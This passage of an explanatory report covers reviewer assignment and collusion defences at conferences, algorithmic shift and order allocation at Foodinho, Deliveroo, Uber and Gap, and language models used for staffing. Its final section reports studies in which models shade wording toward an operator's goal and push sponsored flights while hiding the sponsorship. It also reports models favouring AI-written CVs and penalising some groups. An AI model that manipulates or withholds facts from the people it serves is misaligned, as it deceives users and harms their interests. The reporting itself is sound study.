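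A researcher falsely accused of collusion could lose a paper or their reputation. AAAI has warned that arranging reciprocal reviews can lead to penalties ranging from rejection without review to a ban of several years, so bids alone are poor grounds for punishment. AAAI asks people who report collusion for specific evidence. When two authors end up reviewing each other's papers, it also plans to check whether the text of each review supports the score, which adds evidence that bids can't provide.

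The computer vision conference CVPR and ACL Rolling Review have both dropped bidding to prevent manipulation. However, Hsieh and colleagues found that authors and reviewers working together can manipulate the text scores even without bids. They reported this to the platform that many conferences use, which has since added safeguards. Dropping bids also takes away honest reviewers' say in what they read. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) finds that no technical or institutional defence has so far been enough on its own.

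### Assignment by lottery

Organisers who can't tell who is colluding can still make collusion less reliable. The classical rule always gives the same result for the same scores, so a bid that raises a score far enough is certain to succeed. A *randomised assignment* treats $x_{p,r}$ as a probability. The program first chooses the probabilities, then draws one complete assignment so that each pair appears with its chosen probability.

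The simplest version adds one constraint, $x_{p,r}\le Q$. With $Q=0.5$, nobody can have more than an even chance of getting a particular paper, whatever they bid, but half the time a paper doesn't get its best reviewer. Xing and Brian report that earlier work put the loss of match quality at 5% to 15%. Cui and colleagues lost only 0.1% in their tests, but they set $Q$ at 0.9, which still gives a colluder a 90% chance of getting the paper they want.

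*Perturbed maximisation* spreads the probability more selectively. It replaces $x$ in the total with a function that rises more slowly as $x$ grows, so that the program maximises

$$\sum_{p,r}S_{p,r}\,f(x_{p,r}),\qquad f(x)=x-0.1x^2.$$

NeurIPS used this function in 2024 and 2025. Suppose a paper needs one review and two people are available, with scores of 0.80 and 0.76. A cap of 0.9 alone would give the first a 90% chance of being assigned. With the new function, each increase in the first reviewer's probability adds a little less value than the one before, so the best split is about 62% to 38%. The expected score falls by less than 2%. If the second reviewer scored only 0.60, the first would still get the full 90%. The assignment is therefore most random when the scores are close and the choice of reviewer affects the expected score least.

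A lottery also weakens the trust between colluders. If a reviewer promises to bid on a partner's paper but isn't assigned it, the partner has some reason to suspect a broken promise under a predictable rule. Under a lottery, the reviewer may have kept the promise and lost the draw. Xing and Brian consider this the only defence that undermines partners' ability to enforce a pact, since they can't punish cheating they can't recognise.

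Random draws don't prevent recognisable exchanges of favours, however, so Cui and colleagues added explicit penalties in a method named RAMP. If reviewers $r_1$ and $r_2$ bid on each other's papers, $p_1$ and $p_2$, the program subtracts

$$\lambda\,(x_{p_2,r_1}+x_{p_1,r_2})^2.$$

If only one of two reviewers gets the other's paper, the penalty is $\lambda$. If both do, it is $4\lambda$, so the second assignment adds three times as much penalty as the first. RAMP also includes the penalty for reviewers who have written papers together and the reward for reviewers from different regions. The program can break any of these rules if doing so raises match scores enough.

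The final draw could undo some of this work. Suppose two past co-authors each have a 50% chance of reviewing a paper. If their draws were independent, both would get it a quarter of the time. RAMP instead links their draws where it can, so that when one gets the paper the other doesn't, while each still has a 50% chance.

Cui and colleagues compared five methods on an artificial conference with 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers.

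| Method | Share of highest total score | Pairs who bid on and got each other's papers | Co-authors on the same paper | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical rule | 100% | 86 | 163 | 10 |
| Capped probabilities | 99.9% | 86 | 172 | 10 |
| Perturbed maximisation | 98.0% | 117 | 150 | 29 |
| Strict rules, no lottery | 98.5% | 0 | 0 | 288 |
| RAMP | 97.4% | 1 | 21 | 18 |

The two plain lotteries did not reduce mutual assignments, and perturbed maximisation produced more of them. Strict rules removed them all and lowered the total score less than RAMP did, but took almost five hours and left the result predictable. RAMP randomised the assignment and prevented almost all mutual assignments, but lowered the total score by 2.6%.

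These tests don't measure how much collusion RAMP prevents. The artificial conference had no colluders, so all 86 mutual assignments under the classical rule were coincidences. AAAI's 2026 conference is a more realistic case because it used RAMP on real bids. In the first round, the classical rule would have produced 950 mutual assignments and placed co-authors together 1,028 times. RAMP produced no mutual assignments, placed co-authors together 158 times, and kept 97.2% of the highest possible total. Nobody knows how many of the 950 pairs had made a deal. Some were surely honest specialists with the same interests, who lost a paper they were well qualified to review.

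That loss seems to be small. When Cui and colleagues removed the penalty for mutual bids, the total rose by 0.1%, and removing the reward for regional diversity raised it by 0.8%. Most of the rest of the loss probably comes from the lottery. AAAI has gone further for its 2027 conference. In its main assignment runs, two authors who bid on each other's papers cannot be assigned to review each other. If two authors would get each other's papers without having bid, AAAI applies only a heavy penalty, because a narrow field may have no other suitable reviewers.

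A few papers may also lose much more than the 2.8% average. RAMP still adds up match scores, and none of its three extra terms protects the worst-off paper. Cui and colleagues found that papers in larger subject areas had slightly better scores, as one would expect with more suitable reviewers to choose from. An author in a small field would learn more from the lowest score at the conference than from the total. A further benefit of lotteries is that researchers can use the known probabilities to compare assignment policies afterwards.

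### Word counts against a language model

All these rules depend on the scores they receive, so a better estimate of expertise could help both authors and organisers. *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways to estimate expertise, using 435 requests for telescope time at the European Southern Observatory. Each team that applies there must name one member to review other teams' requests. For each request, every method ranked all 379 reviewers by expertise, and a good method should put the team's own reviewer near the top.

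The best method was *TF-IDF*, a decades-old formula that counts the words two texts share and gives more weight to rare ones. It put the right person in the top 25 for 79.5% of requests, compared with 70.3% for keywords that reviewers had chosen for themselves and 51.5% for the language model GPT-4o mini. Amado Olivo and colleagues think that language models smooth over fine differences in vocabulary between subfields. An astronomer who writes about one rare kind of star may then get a reviewer who knows stars in general.

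The comparison is narrower than its title suggests. GPT-4o mini was the only generative model tested, and by late 2026 it was old and small. The task also suits word counting, because people tend to use the same terms in their requests as in their papers. In a second test, the researchers compared the rankings with what reviewers said about their own expertise on the requests they had received. TF-IDF still came first, with a score of 0.832, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but GPT-4o mini (0.811) beat the keywords (0.789). Word counts have another advantage whichever model is strongest, because an organiser can show a doubtful author exactly which words led to the choice of reviewer.

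### Extra reviews for borderline papers

A conference with more reviewers than it needs could follow max-min fairness and give the extra reviews to the papers with the weakest reviewers. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* instead proposes using a language model to direct them to borderline papers, where another review is most likely to change the decision. AAAI already does something similar after the first round, when it can reject papers with overwhelmingly negative reviews and assign more reviewers to others. The new proposal would allocate the extra reviews before any human has read the papers.

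In a trial on 1,000 papers from ICLR 2025, another large machine-learning conference, GPT-5-mini compared papers two at a time and chose the better one. The 20,000 comparisons cost about $120, and a statistical model turned the results into a ranking. The researchers marked the 30% of papers around the acceptance line as borderline. Of these, 41% were also borderline by the human reviewers' scores and decisions, compared with the 30% expected from a random choice.

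The expected number of improved decisions, compared with placing the extra reviews at random, is

$$(\rho s-s^2)\,N\,\Delta.$$

Here $N$ is the number of papers, $s$ is the share that can get an extra review, and $\rho$ is the share of the papers the model chooses that are truly borderline. $\Delta$ is how much more often one review changes the decision for a borderline paper than for other papers. With $N=30{,}000$, $s=0.3$, $\rho=0.41$ and $\Delta=0.024$, the result is about 24 better decisions from 9,000 extra reviews.

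The 95% confidence interval for $\Delta$ runs from 0.003 to 0.045, so the number of decisions could be anywhere from 3 to 45. To estimate $\Delta$, the researchers removed one existing review at a time and checked whether a formula fitted to past decisions then predicted a different decision. This shows that borderline decisions are sensitive to a single review, but not that an extra review makes them right.

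The proposal also puts the organisers' interests ahead of some authors'. The organisers want each review to improve as many decisions as possible, and a fourth opinion on a hopeless paper seldom changes the decision, but the paper's author may still want that opinion as advice for the next version. The researchers acknowledge this objection and reply that conferences can offer feedback and mentoring in other ways. They also concede that the model may favour some kinds of paper, but argue that the harm is limited because humans still decide what to accept and never see the ranking.

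To make the ranking harder to exploit, they suggest assigning some of the extra reviews at random, so that no one can infer from a fourth review that a paper is borderline. A conference could announce this policy, and an author with three reviews would still not know whether the model had rated the paper too weak or too strong to need a fourth, or whether the decision had been random.

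## How platforms and employers' software allocate tasks and shifts

Delivery and taxi apps mostly pay by the job, so the software that assigns jobs also determines how much each person earns. A courier who gets no orders loses a day's pay, which is a bigger loss than the few hours a reviewer spends on an unsuitable paper. Shops and other employers use related software to fill shifts, and their staff may care more about knowing their hours in advance than about which task they get.

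### From forecast to offer

Allocation starts with a *demand forecast*, an estimate of how many jobs will come up in each place and hour. A company can use it to limit how many people work at once, which protects the income of those who get a place but shuts out everyone else. It can also share the forecast with workers. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a study of Uber's British drivers, one driver suggests that the company advise people which hours to work. Drivers now have to guess when passengers will want rides.

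*Eligibility* rules then narrow who can get a job. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, lists the criteria used by Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo. They include the courier's vehicle, how far it can reasonably go, the phone's battery and the cash the courier is carrying. Foodinho also suspended accounts automatically, for example when documents expired or a courier needed a medical check. A company could protect workers' rest at this step by excluding anyone who has worked too long, but none of the listed criteria was a limit on hours.

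*Ranking* determines which eligible person comes first. For single orders, Foodinho's list of factors included couriers' positions and the distances involved, but not how long each courier had been waiting. A courier who had earned nothing for an hour therefore had no priority over one who had just finished a delivery. For shifts, companies have ranked people by their past behaviour.

The *offer* gives the worker a chance to refuse. How useful that chance is depends on what information the offer includes and how long the worker has to answer. In an earlier version of Foodinho's system, an order went to someone else if the courier didn't accept it within 60 seconds. Uber drivers see what a trip will pay them but not what the passenger pays, and the company forbids them to ask. The software then records the worker's answer, which may affect later rankings.

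### What Foodinho's score rewarded

Foodinho gave each courier an "excellence score" from 0 to 5. Couriers with higher scores had priority when the company opened shifts for booking, at 4 p.m. on Mondays and Thursdays. Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary of a 2021 decision by the Garante, gives the weights in an older version of the score. By 2023 the weights differed between cities. Florence's were as follows:

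| | 2021 decision | Florence, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Customers' ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Work in busy hours | 35% | 17% |
| Turning up for booked shifts | – | 5% |
| Shops' and restaurants' ratings | 5% | – |
| "Platform productivity" | 35% | – |

The busy hours were usually three hours at dinner time on Saturday and three on Sunday. A courier in Florence who has children at home and never works those hours would get 0 for that part of her score. Her total then couldn't exceed 4.15, while someone who gets 0 for turning up could still reach 4.75. The courier with children would also miss the hours with the most orders, which would lower the part of her score with the largest weight.

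Foodinho rescaled each part of a courier's score across the city's fleet, so that the lowest courier got 0 and the highest got 5. If customers' ratings in a city ran from 4 to 5, a courier rated 4.2 got 1. Couriers were therefore competing with each other, and if they all improved by the same amount, nobody's score rose.

The score could also reinforce itself, because couriers who had delivered many orders could book the best shifts, where they would deliver many more. However, a week's holiday did not lower the score directly, because it covered the last 28 days on which a courier had used the app, not the last 28 calendar days.

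### What happens after a refusal

The older score penalised couriers who refused an order or were slow to accept it, according to Wikilabour (2021). In December 2022, Foodinho told the Garante that this no longer happened. It said that passing an order to another courier affected neither the score nor the chance of further orders, and that the company never closed an account because someone had refused work.

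Inspectors then found that Foodinho's systems listed "Many reassignments" and "Bad rating" among the reasons for blocking or closing accounts. Foodinho replied that these options came with Glovo's standard software and that nobody used them in Italy. The Garante concluded that staff had used them, and Foodinho removed them in February 2024. Foodinho also defended its power to withdraw a shift's guarantee when couriers passed orders on, arguing that this protected customers and did not reduce anyone's opportunities to work.

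Refusing work can make a worker feel pressure to accept the next offer, even if the software doesn't penalize refusals. One Uber driver described turning down two trips, hearing nothing for a while and wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" The driver then felt obliged to accept the next offer. Workers who can't tell a penalty from an ordinary lull have reason to act as if refusals are penalized.

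Binns and colleagues found that drivers whose hourly pay didn't fall after a change in Uber's pricing tended to accept more of the trips they were offered. The difference was small, and it could arise even if Uber didn't penalize drivers for declining trips, because a driver who accepts more trips will usually spend less time waiting.

### Deliveroo and the missed shift

In Italy, riders for Deliveroo, another delivery company, could book the following week's sessions every Monday. The 15% with the best statistics could start booking at 11 a.m., the next 25% at 3 p.m. and everyone else at 5 p.m. One rider testified to being able to book about 40 hours when in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third. Deliveroo's witness agreed that the first group had more choice.

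Two measures, based on 14 days of work, determined a rider's group. One counted the booked sessions that the rider had not logged in to within 15 minutes of the start. The other counted how often the rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday. Deliveroo had explained this in riders' contracts and on its website, but did not publish how it calculated the measures.

Three unions sued because a rider who went on strike during a booked session would fall in the ranking and so lose future work. Deliveroo replied that booking was optional, since riders could also log in without a booking wherever places remained. It said riders could cancel until a session began, or log in and refuse every order. It also argued that the system helped riders as a whole by freeing places that would otherwise go unused. Deliveroo added that the software had no information about why a rider was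 absent, which it considered appropriate for self-employed people.

The Tribunale di Bologna (2021) rejected these arguments. To log in, a striker had to travel to the delivery zone, which amounts to turning up for work. Cancelling in advance would let the company find a replacement and defeat the strike. In at least some areas, riders seemed to have few chances to work without a booking. The court also found that staff corrected riders' statistics in two situations, when the app crashed and when an accident kept a rider from the shifts that followed. Deliveroo could therefore have taken account of strikes, illness or the care of a sick child, but chose not to.

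The court ruled that this was *indirect discrimination*, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling. The unions claimed that Deliveroo had introduced the ranking when riders began to strike, but they did not have to prove that the company meant to punish strikers.

The claimants in the Deliveroo case didn't need the company's formula, because once they had presented facts that suggested discrimination, Deliveroo had to show that there was none. Its failure to explain the calculation counted against it. The case is therefore useful to an auditor who can observe a rule's effects but can't inspect the rule.

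Deliveroo had dropped the ranking in November 2020, shortly before the ruling. Its spokesperson called the ranking "a historic optional booking model" and emphasised riders' flexibility, in a statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*. The company had told the court that a separate algorithm, Frank, assigned orders without using riders' statistics. The Garante later fined Deliveroo €2.5 million, partly for not being open enough about how it assigned orders or shifts, the legal news site JD Supra reports.

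### Foodinho and the human in the loop

In 2021 the Garante fined Foodinho for the first time, imposing a €2.6 million penalty over its management of about 19,000 riders. The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported that the company had not properly explained its automatic order system to them. It also gave them no adequate way to contest a decision or have a person review it. The Garante applied this criticism to both the excellence score and Jarvis, the software that assigned orders.

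A second investigation followed in 2022, after a rider died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence and the system automatically sent a message saying his account was closed. This time Foodinho argued that riders chose their own shifts and that no important decision was fully automatic.

The Garante checked the first claim against the company's booking records. In Rome and Milan, some shifts were full every day, so riders with low scores could not have booked them. Foodinho had also said that it penalised missed shifts because an absent rider harms others who could have taken the place, which makes sense only if places are scarce.

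To support its second claim, Foodinho submitted an expert report, which found that staff had made 198 manual changes across Italy in seven days. The Garante considered this far too few for a workforce of thousands. The changes also corrected scores and shift capacity after the event, while the software still calculated the scores on its own. Riders who disagreed with customers' ratings could complain only in general terms, because the app did not show which order had led to which rating.

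The inspectors also found a second number attached to each rider, labelled "rating", whose meaning the company could not explain at first. It was left over from an older version of the app and had been fixed at 4.5 for every Italian rider since 2021, so it could not affect who got work. If it had varied, it could have influenced assignments without the operator's knowledge.

The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million and ordered it to prevent improper or discriminatory uses of scores based on customer feedback, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that Foodinho said it would not contest the measures and would pay the fine at a reduced rate, and that the Garante gave it 90 more days to comply. In its defence, the company had pointed out that it had taken on 120,857 couriers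 in Italy since 2016, and argued that some standardisation was unavoidable at that scale. The number also reflects how easily people could get this work. Neither is a reason to keep couriers from seeing which delivery a complaint was about.

### Uber drivers' pay and waiting time

The Italian cases showed how Deliveroo's and Foodinho's systems worked, but not how much workers earned. Binns and colleagues studied Uber drivers' earnings with the help of Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that represents gig workers. For the study, 258 British drivers used their legal right to a copy of their data and contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

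Until early 2023, Uber kept a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. It then introduced *dynamic pricing*, in which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip. The software uses factors such as place, time and the chance of a cancellation, but Uber has not disclosed all of them.

The results depend on what counts as working time. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available, but Uber pays them only for driving to a passenger and carrying out the trip. Uber and its drivers therefore have different interests in how many drivers are on the road.

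Suppose Uber passengers in one district request twelve trips an hour, and each trip takes a driver half an hour, including the drive to the pick-up. That makes six hours of paid work. If ten drivers are logged in, each is busy 60% of the time. If two more log in, each is busy 50% of the time and earns a sixth less per hour. Uber pays drivers the same total as before, and passengers get a car sooner because a free one is more likely to be nearby.

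Passengers benefit from shorter waits and the two newcomers benefit from easy access to work, but the other ten drivers are worse off as a result.

Binns and colleagues calculated average pay per hour in both ways, adjusted for inflation but before fuel, insurance and other costs.

| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Per hour logged in | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Per hour driving to or with a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 |

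Pay per logged-in hour fell by 14%, but pay per hour of driving by only 3%. Dividing the first pay figure by the second suggests that drivers were busy for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after it. By that estimate, the extra waiting accounts for roughly four fifths of the fall in pay per logged-in hour. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

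Uber's average share of fares stayed at 25%, in line with its claim that the share was stable, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it lost money. It tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, so the same average percentage brought in more money. After paying drivers, but before its other costs, Uber kept £8.47 per hour of driving between 2020 and early 2022, and £11.70 in 2023 and 2024. The earlier period includes the pandemic, so the comparison is imperfect.

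The averages also leave out differences between drivers. Of the 114 who worked throughout the year before the change and the year after it, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had similar earnings beforehand.

The evidence that dynamic pricing caused all this is weaker. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited many new drivers around the same time, which would have increased waiting even under the old prices. Passenger demand and traffic may have changed too. The 258 drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and people who sign up with an organisation like Worker Info Exchange may be more likely to have had problems with Uber. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't isolate the effect of the new prices.

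They also tested whether a driver's experience still helped predict what a trip would pay. They fitted a statistical model to one year's trips and used it to predict pay for the next year's. A score of 1 meant perfect predictions, and 0 meant no better than guessing the average. The model based on 2021 scored 0.84 on trips in 2022, but the one based on 2022 scored −54 on trips in 2023, far worse than guessing the average. The model based on 2023 scored 0.89 on trips in 2024, so pay became predictable again once there was a year of experience to learn from.

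The collapse in 2023 may also be partly due to the data. A model based on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, which is hard to explain if dynamic pricing had made all earlier experience useless. Uber changed the contents of some records in February 2022, which could have made 2022 a poor year to learn from.

Drivers also worry that Uber sets each person's offers according to what they are likely to accept. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behaviour. The British union federation TUC describes dynamic pay as a constant test of how little people will work for, and says the results shape who gets which jobs. The evidence so far does not establish that Uber tailors offers in this way. Showing that would require comparing what Uber offered different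 drivers for similar trips at the same time, including the offers they refused.

### Steadier shifts at Gap

Employers who schedule shifts are similarly tempted to make workers absorb changes in demand, calling them in when the forecast rises and cutting their hours when it falls. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, tested more stable schedules at the clothing retailer Gap.

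Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* describes a nine-month experiment in 2015 and 2016 that randomly assigned 19 of 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago to improve their schedules. The changes included fixed start and end times and a core schedule with the same shifts every week. Productivity rose by 5.1%, because sales rose by 3.3% and the stores used 1.8% less labour. Staff worked harder and were late less often.

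An early report, Bauld (2018), gave a larger increase of 7% in median sales. With only 28 stores, an estimate can change considerably with the method of analysis, so the later figure of 3.3% is safer to use. That is still a gain, and managers might have expected the change to cost money.

At the software company that Cowgill and colleagues studied, giving workers what they wanted lowered the employer's score. At Gap, the interests of workers and employer partly coincided, but the usual way of scheduling did not account for this. A program that minimises the difference between staffing and forecast demand counts every idle hour as a loss, but does not count the lateness caused by changing someone's shift. Without a trial like Gap's, an employer may never discover that the program's objective differs from its own.

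The trial was small and did not involve modern AI. It tested several changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. But a company could repeat it with any scheduling software by giving randomly chosen sites steadier shifts and comparing their sales, lateness and resignations with those at other sites.

### What managers report

This kind of software is now common outside the platforms too. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. In the United States, about 90% said their firms had tools that instruct workers, compared with 25% in Japan. Across all six countries, tools that reward good performance (23%) were more common than tools that punish poor performance (14%).

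*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) found that 60% of the managers surveyed thought algorithmic management tools improved their decisions, mainly because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. They also often reported greater satisfaction with their own jobs. The survey did not ask the workers managed with these tools.

Even so, nearly two thirds of the managers who used the tools had noticed at least one problem. Twenty-eight percent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, 27% thought the software did not protect workers' health adequately, and 27% could not follow its logic, which makes it hard for them to correct a schedule.

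Nearly 90% said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or consultation with workers, but the survey did not establish whether the safeguards work. Foodinho also had a complaints procedure.

### How far this applies to salaried staff

An engineer like Ines earns her salary even when she has no project. Her company pays for her idle time, so it has a reason to limit it that Uber lacks. The findings about Uber drivers' pay therefore have little relevance to her, though they are more relevant to consultants whose bonuses depend on the hours they bill to clients.

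She is also more likely to have a manager who can intervene. *The Algorithmic Management of work and its implications in different contexts*, a European Commission paper, holds that management cannot be fully automated in regular workplaces. But a manager who approves every proposal protects her no more than Foodinho's 198 corrections protected workers there.

The Bologna ruling applies more directly to salaried work. Suppose Ines's company ranks engineers by how many projects they finished in the past year. A colleague who took four months of parental leave will have finished fewer and will rank lower for the next opening, even though nobody intended to penalise parents. If the company already adjusts the ranking when a client cancels a project, it can hardly argue that it can't adjust for leave.

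Refusals could matter in the same way. If Ines turns down the archive project and the marketplace counts this against her, she may appear lower in the list when the head of analytics looks for candidates. She would hear nothing from analytics and would probably assume they had found someone better. Her company could leave refusals out of the ranking and tell staff so, but it would also have to check that the software works that way. Foodinho assured the Garante that refusing orders had no such consequences, but its list of reasons for closing an account still included "Many reassignments".

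## What changes when the matchmaker is a language model

Italian regulators could list the weights in Foodinho's score. If Ines's company asks a language model who should join the archive team, there are no such weights to list. In its prompt, the company might ask for a strong engineer and tell the model to consider people's career wishes, but it doesn't specify how much match score it would give up to let Ines learn Python. An explicit rule sets that tradeoff with the weight $w$, which an auditor can look up. A language model makes the tradeoff anew in each answer, influenced by training that nobody can read as a formula.

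In return, the model can use information that an optimiser can't. If a project report mentions that Ines wrote a Python script to tidy some data, the model can count that as experience even though her skills list leaves it out. Researchers are already building such systems. *StaffPro* (2025), for example, is a language-model agent that combines staffing projects with profiling workers.

A model that converses well may still allocate badly. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested models as allocators and scored each one by multiplying its fairness by its efficiency. The resulting ranking was very different from a popular ranking of general conversational ability.

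### One staffing request, two audiences

Suppose the head of archive asks the company's assistant to suggest an engineer. The model receives this request and the company's standing instructions, which include a note that archive is a priority because nobody has volunteered. The software searches the personnel records and gives the model the twenty that best fit the request. Anyone the search misses can't make the shortlist, however good the model's judgement. The model then ranks Ines first and Tomas second.

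The assistant tells the head of archive that Ines has the best Java record, has never refused a transfer and seems unlikely to resign. The company also has the assistant write to Ines to praise her Java work, describe archive as important to the company and mention that its last lead engineer got promoted. Every statement in both messages may be true, but Ines doesn't learn that nobody volunteered or that her willingness to move helped put her at the top of the list, and the head of archive doesn't learn that she wants to write Python.

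An optimiser produces one table of scores, which the company could show to both of them. A language model writes a separate account for each reader, and the accounts can differ even if the company never asks for that. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured how an institution's goal changes the way models present a fixed set of facts. Each model received three facts in favour of a decision and three against, and had to write a short summary to help someone decide. One system prompt was neutral, and the other gave the model a role in an institution and a goal, such as getting people to accept a change.

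Across 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations, the summaries included about 99% of the facts on both sides, with or without the goal. The goal mainly affected order and wording. With the goal, favourable facts came before unfavourable ones about 11 percentage points more often. The wording also shifted towards the goal in all 12 configurations, by about as much as if one statement in five had gone from neutral to favourable. An example of such a shift is writing "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900. Workplace scenarios were among the most affected.

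The scenarios were invented and a language model judged the wording, but the test is easy to repeat on a real assistant. Ines's company could generate her message with and without the line about archive being a priority and compare the two, though checking only for missing facts would probably find nothing.

Such differences matter only if they influence readers. *The Illusion of Choice* reports that manipulated assistants lowered people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points in an artificial decision task with known right answers. Those assistants also drew on corrupted sources, so a promotional tone alone would probably have a smaller effect.

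### When the operator's interest conflicts with the user's

Some of the clearest evidence on conflicts of interest comes from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged, but did not require, the model to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model could offer a sponsored flight or another that cost about half as much.

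Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

When Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20%, the models responded less consistently to its size than to how much the extra cost would matter to the user. Many models favoured the company, but not in proportion to what it stood to gain, whereas a program built to maximise commission would respond to the commission's size.

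Direct instructions also didn't reliably control how much weight the models gave to the customer's and the company's interests. Most models moved in the intended direction when the prompt told them to serve only the customer, only the company or both equally, but many stopped well short of fully favoring one side. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when the prompt told them to consider only the customer's interests.

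In another experiment, the user had already chosen the cheaper airline. When models brought up the sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time, though Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. With the same request, the rate for the OpenAI models fell from 53.0% to zero.

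Exact rates in this kind of research can depend on small technical choices. An early version of Maier and colleagues' software gave a rate of 4.7% because the model that graded the answers ran out of space before it gave a verdict. The general pattern, which two teams have found in different sets of models, is more reliable than any single percentage.

In staffing, as in the flight results, the company can state a preference in a prompt that the user can't see. But paying double for a similar flight is plainly bad for the user, whereas a year in archive might turn out well for Ines. Her employer also has a better claim to direct her work than a travel site has to direct a customer's spending. A model might therefore favour the employer more readily, and Ines would find it harder to prove that it had. Given the flight results, it is unsafe to assume that an assistant puts the employee first,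 but they don't show how often it will favour the employer.

Asking for a table should help at work too. Ines could ask the assistant to compare the projects by skills, length and workload before she asks which one suits her. This won't help if the company has removed analytics from the data, or if the head of archive is the one asking.

### Which candidates the model prefers

A model may also favour certain people without being asked to. One possible reason is how their profiles are written. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots became common. They had several models each write a new opening summary based on the rest of the CV. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one for the same person, without seeing the rest of the CV.

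After adjusting for length, tone, vocabulary and other features of the text, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models still preferred their own version by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which means it chose its own version about 91% of the time. Statistical adjustments can miss differences in quality, but the three models the team compared with human readers consistently chose their own summaries even when the readers preferred the human-written ones.

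"Self-preference" may be too narrow a name for this. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more than half the time. With human judgements as the measure of quality, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own writing over another model's. Whether candidates use AI at all may therefore matter more than whether they use the same model as the employer.

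Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations, with four interview places for five human-written and five AI-written CVs. Candidates with AI-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview. The effect should be smaller in project staffing, where the model also has access to past projects and reviews, and where candidates differ in more than their writing. It could still matter when software uses summaries to cut thousands of profiles to twenty.

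Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text reduced its preference for the AI version from 82 points to 61. Having it vote alongside two small models with little such preference reduced the figure to 30, which means the group still chose the AI version 65% of the time. An employer could also have one model write everyone's summary from the same records. Tomas would then gain nothing from having polished his profile with a chatbot.

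*Group membership* can also affect the choice. *Once Upon a Team* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to project staffing. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek Chat groups of ten real developers' profiles from the code-sharing site GitHub. Each model picked a team of six and gave every member a task. They ran each of 100 groups ten times per model, for 3,000 decisions in all.

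All three models were much less likely to choose people who use they/them pronouns than people who use he/him. If a he/him developer had a 60% chance of selection, the estimates imply that an otherwise similar they/them developer would have a chance of about 5% with GPT-4o-mini or Claude, and 20% with DeepSeek. Only GPT-4o-mini was significantly less likely to choose she/her users than he/him users, with a chance of about 54% in the same example. All three models favoured Nigerians over Americans, although the study's introduction states that Nigerians were at a disadvantage. Task assignments didn't always follow stereotypes, since DeepSeek was less likely to assign she/her users than he/him users to clerical or supportive work instead of coding.

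Parziale and colleagues compared different people and adjusted for the skills and experience mentioned in their profiles. They did not change the pronouns on otherwise identical profiles, so some of the differences may have other causes. They also repeated each group ten times, which adds less evidence than testing ten new groups would.

Experiments that do change only a person's group tend to find smaller effects. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, Rozado (2026) swapped gender labels on pairs of profiles. Most models chose women slightly more often for promotions and other favourable outcomes. Removing the gender field reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it, probably because names still indicated gender.

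Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, put different Indian names on the same CVs and found no overall penalty for surnames associated with protected castes and tribes. But individual scores varied widely. One model gave the same CV 55 out of 100 under one surname and 78 under another, and similar gaps occurred in the opposite direction. A company that checked only group averages would miss these gaps, even though an engineer who scored 55 might lose a place on a project as a result.

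### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

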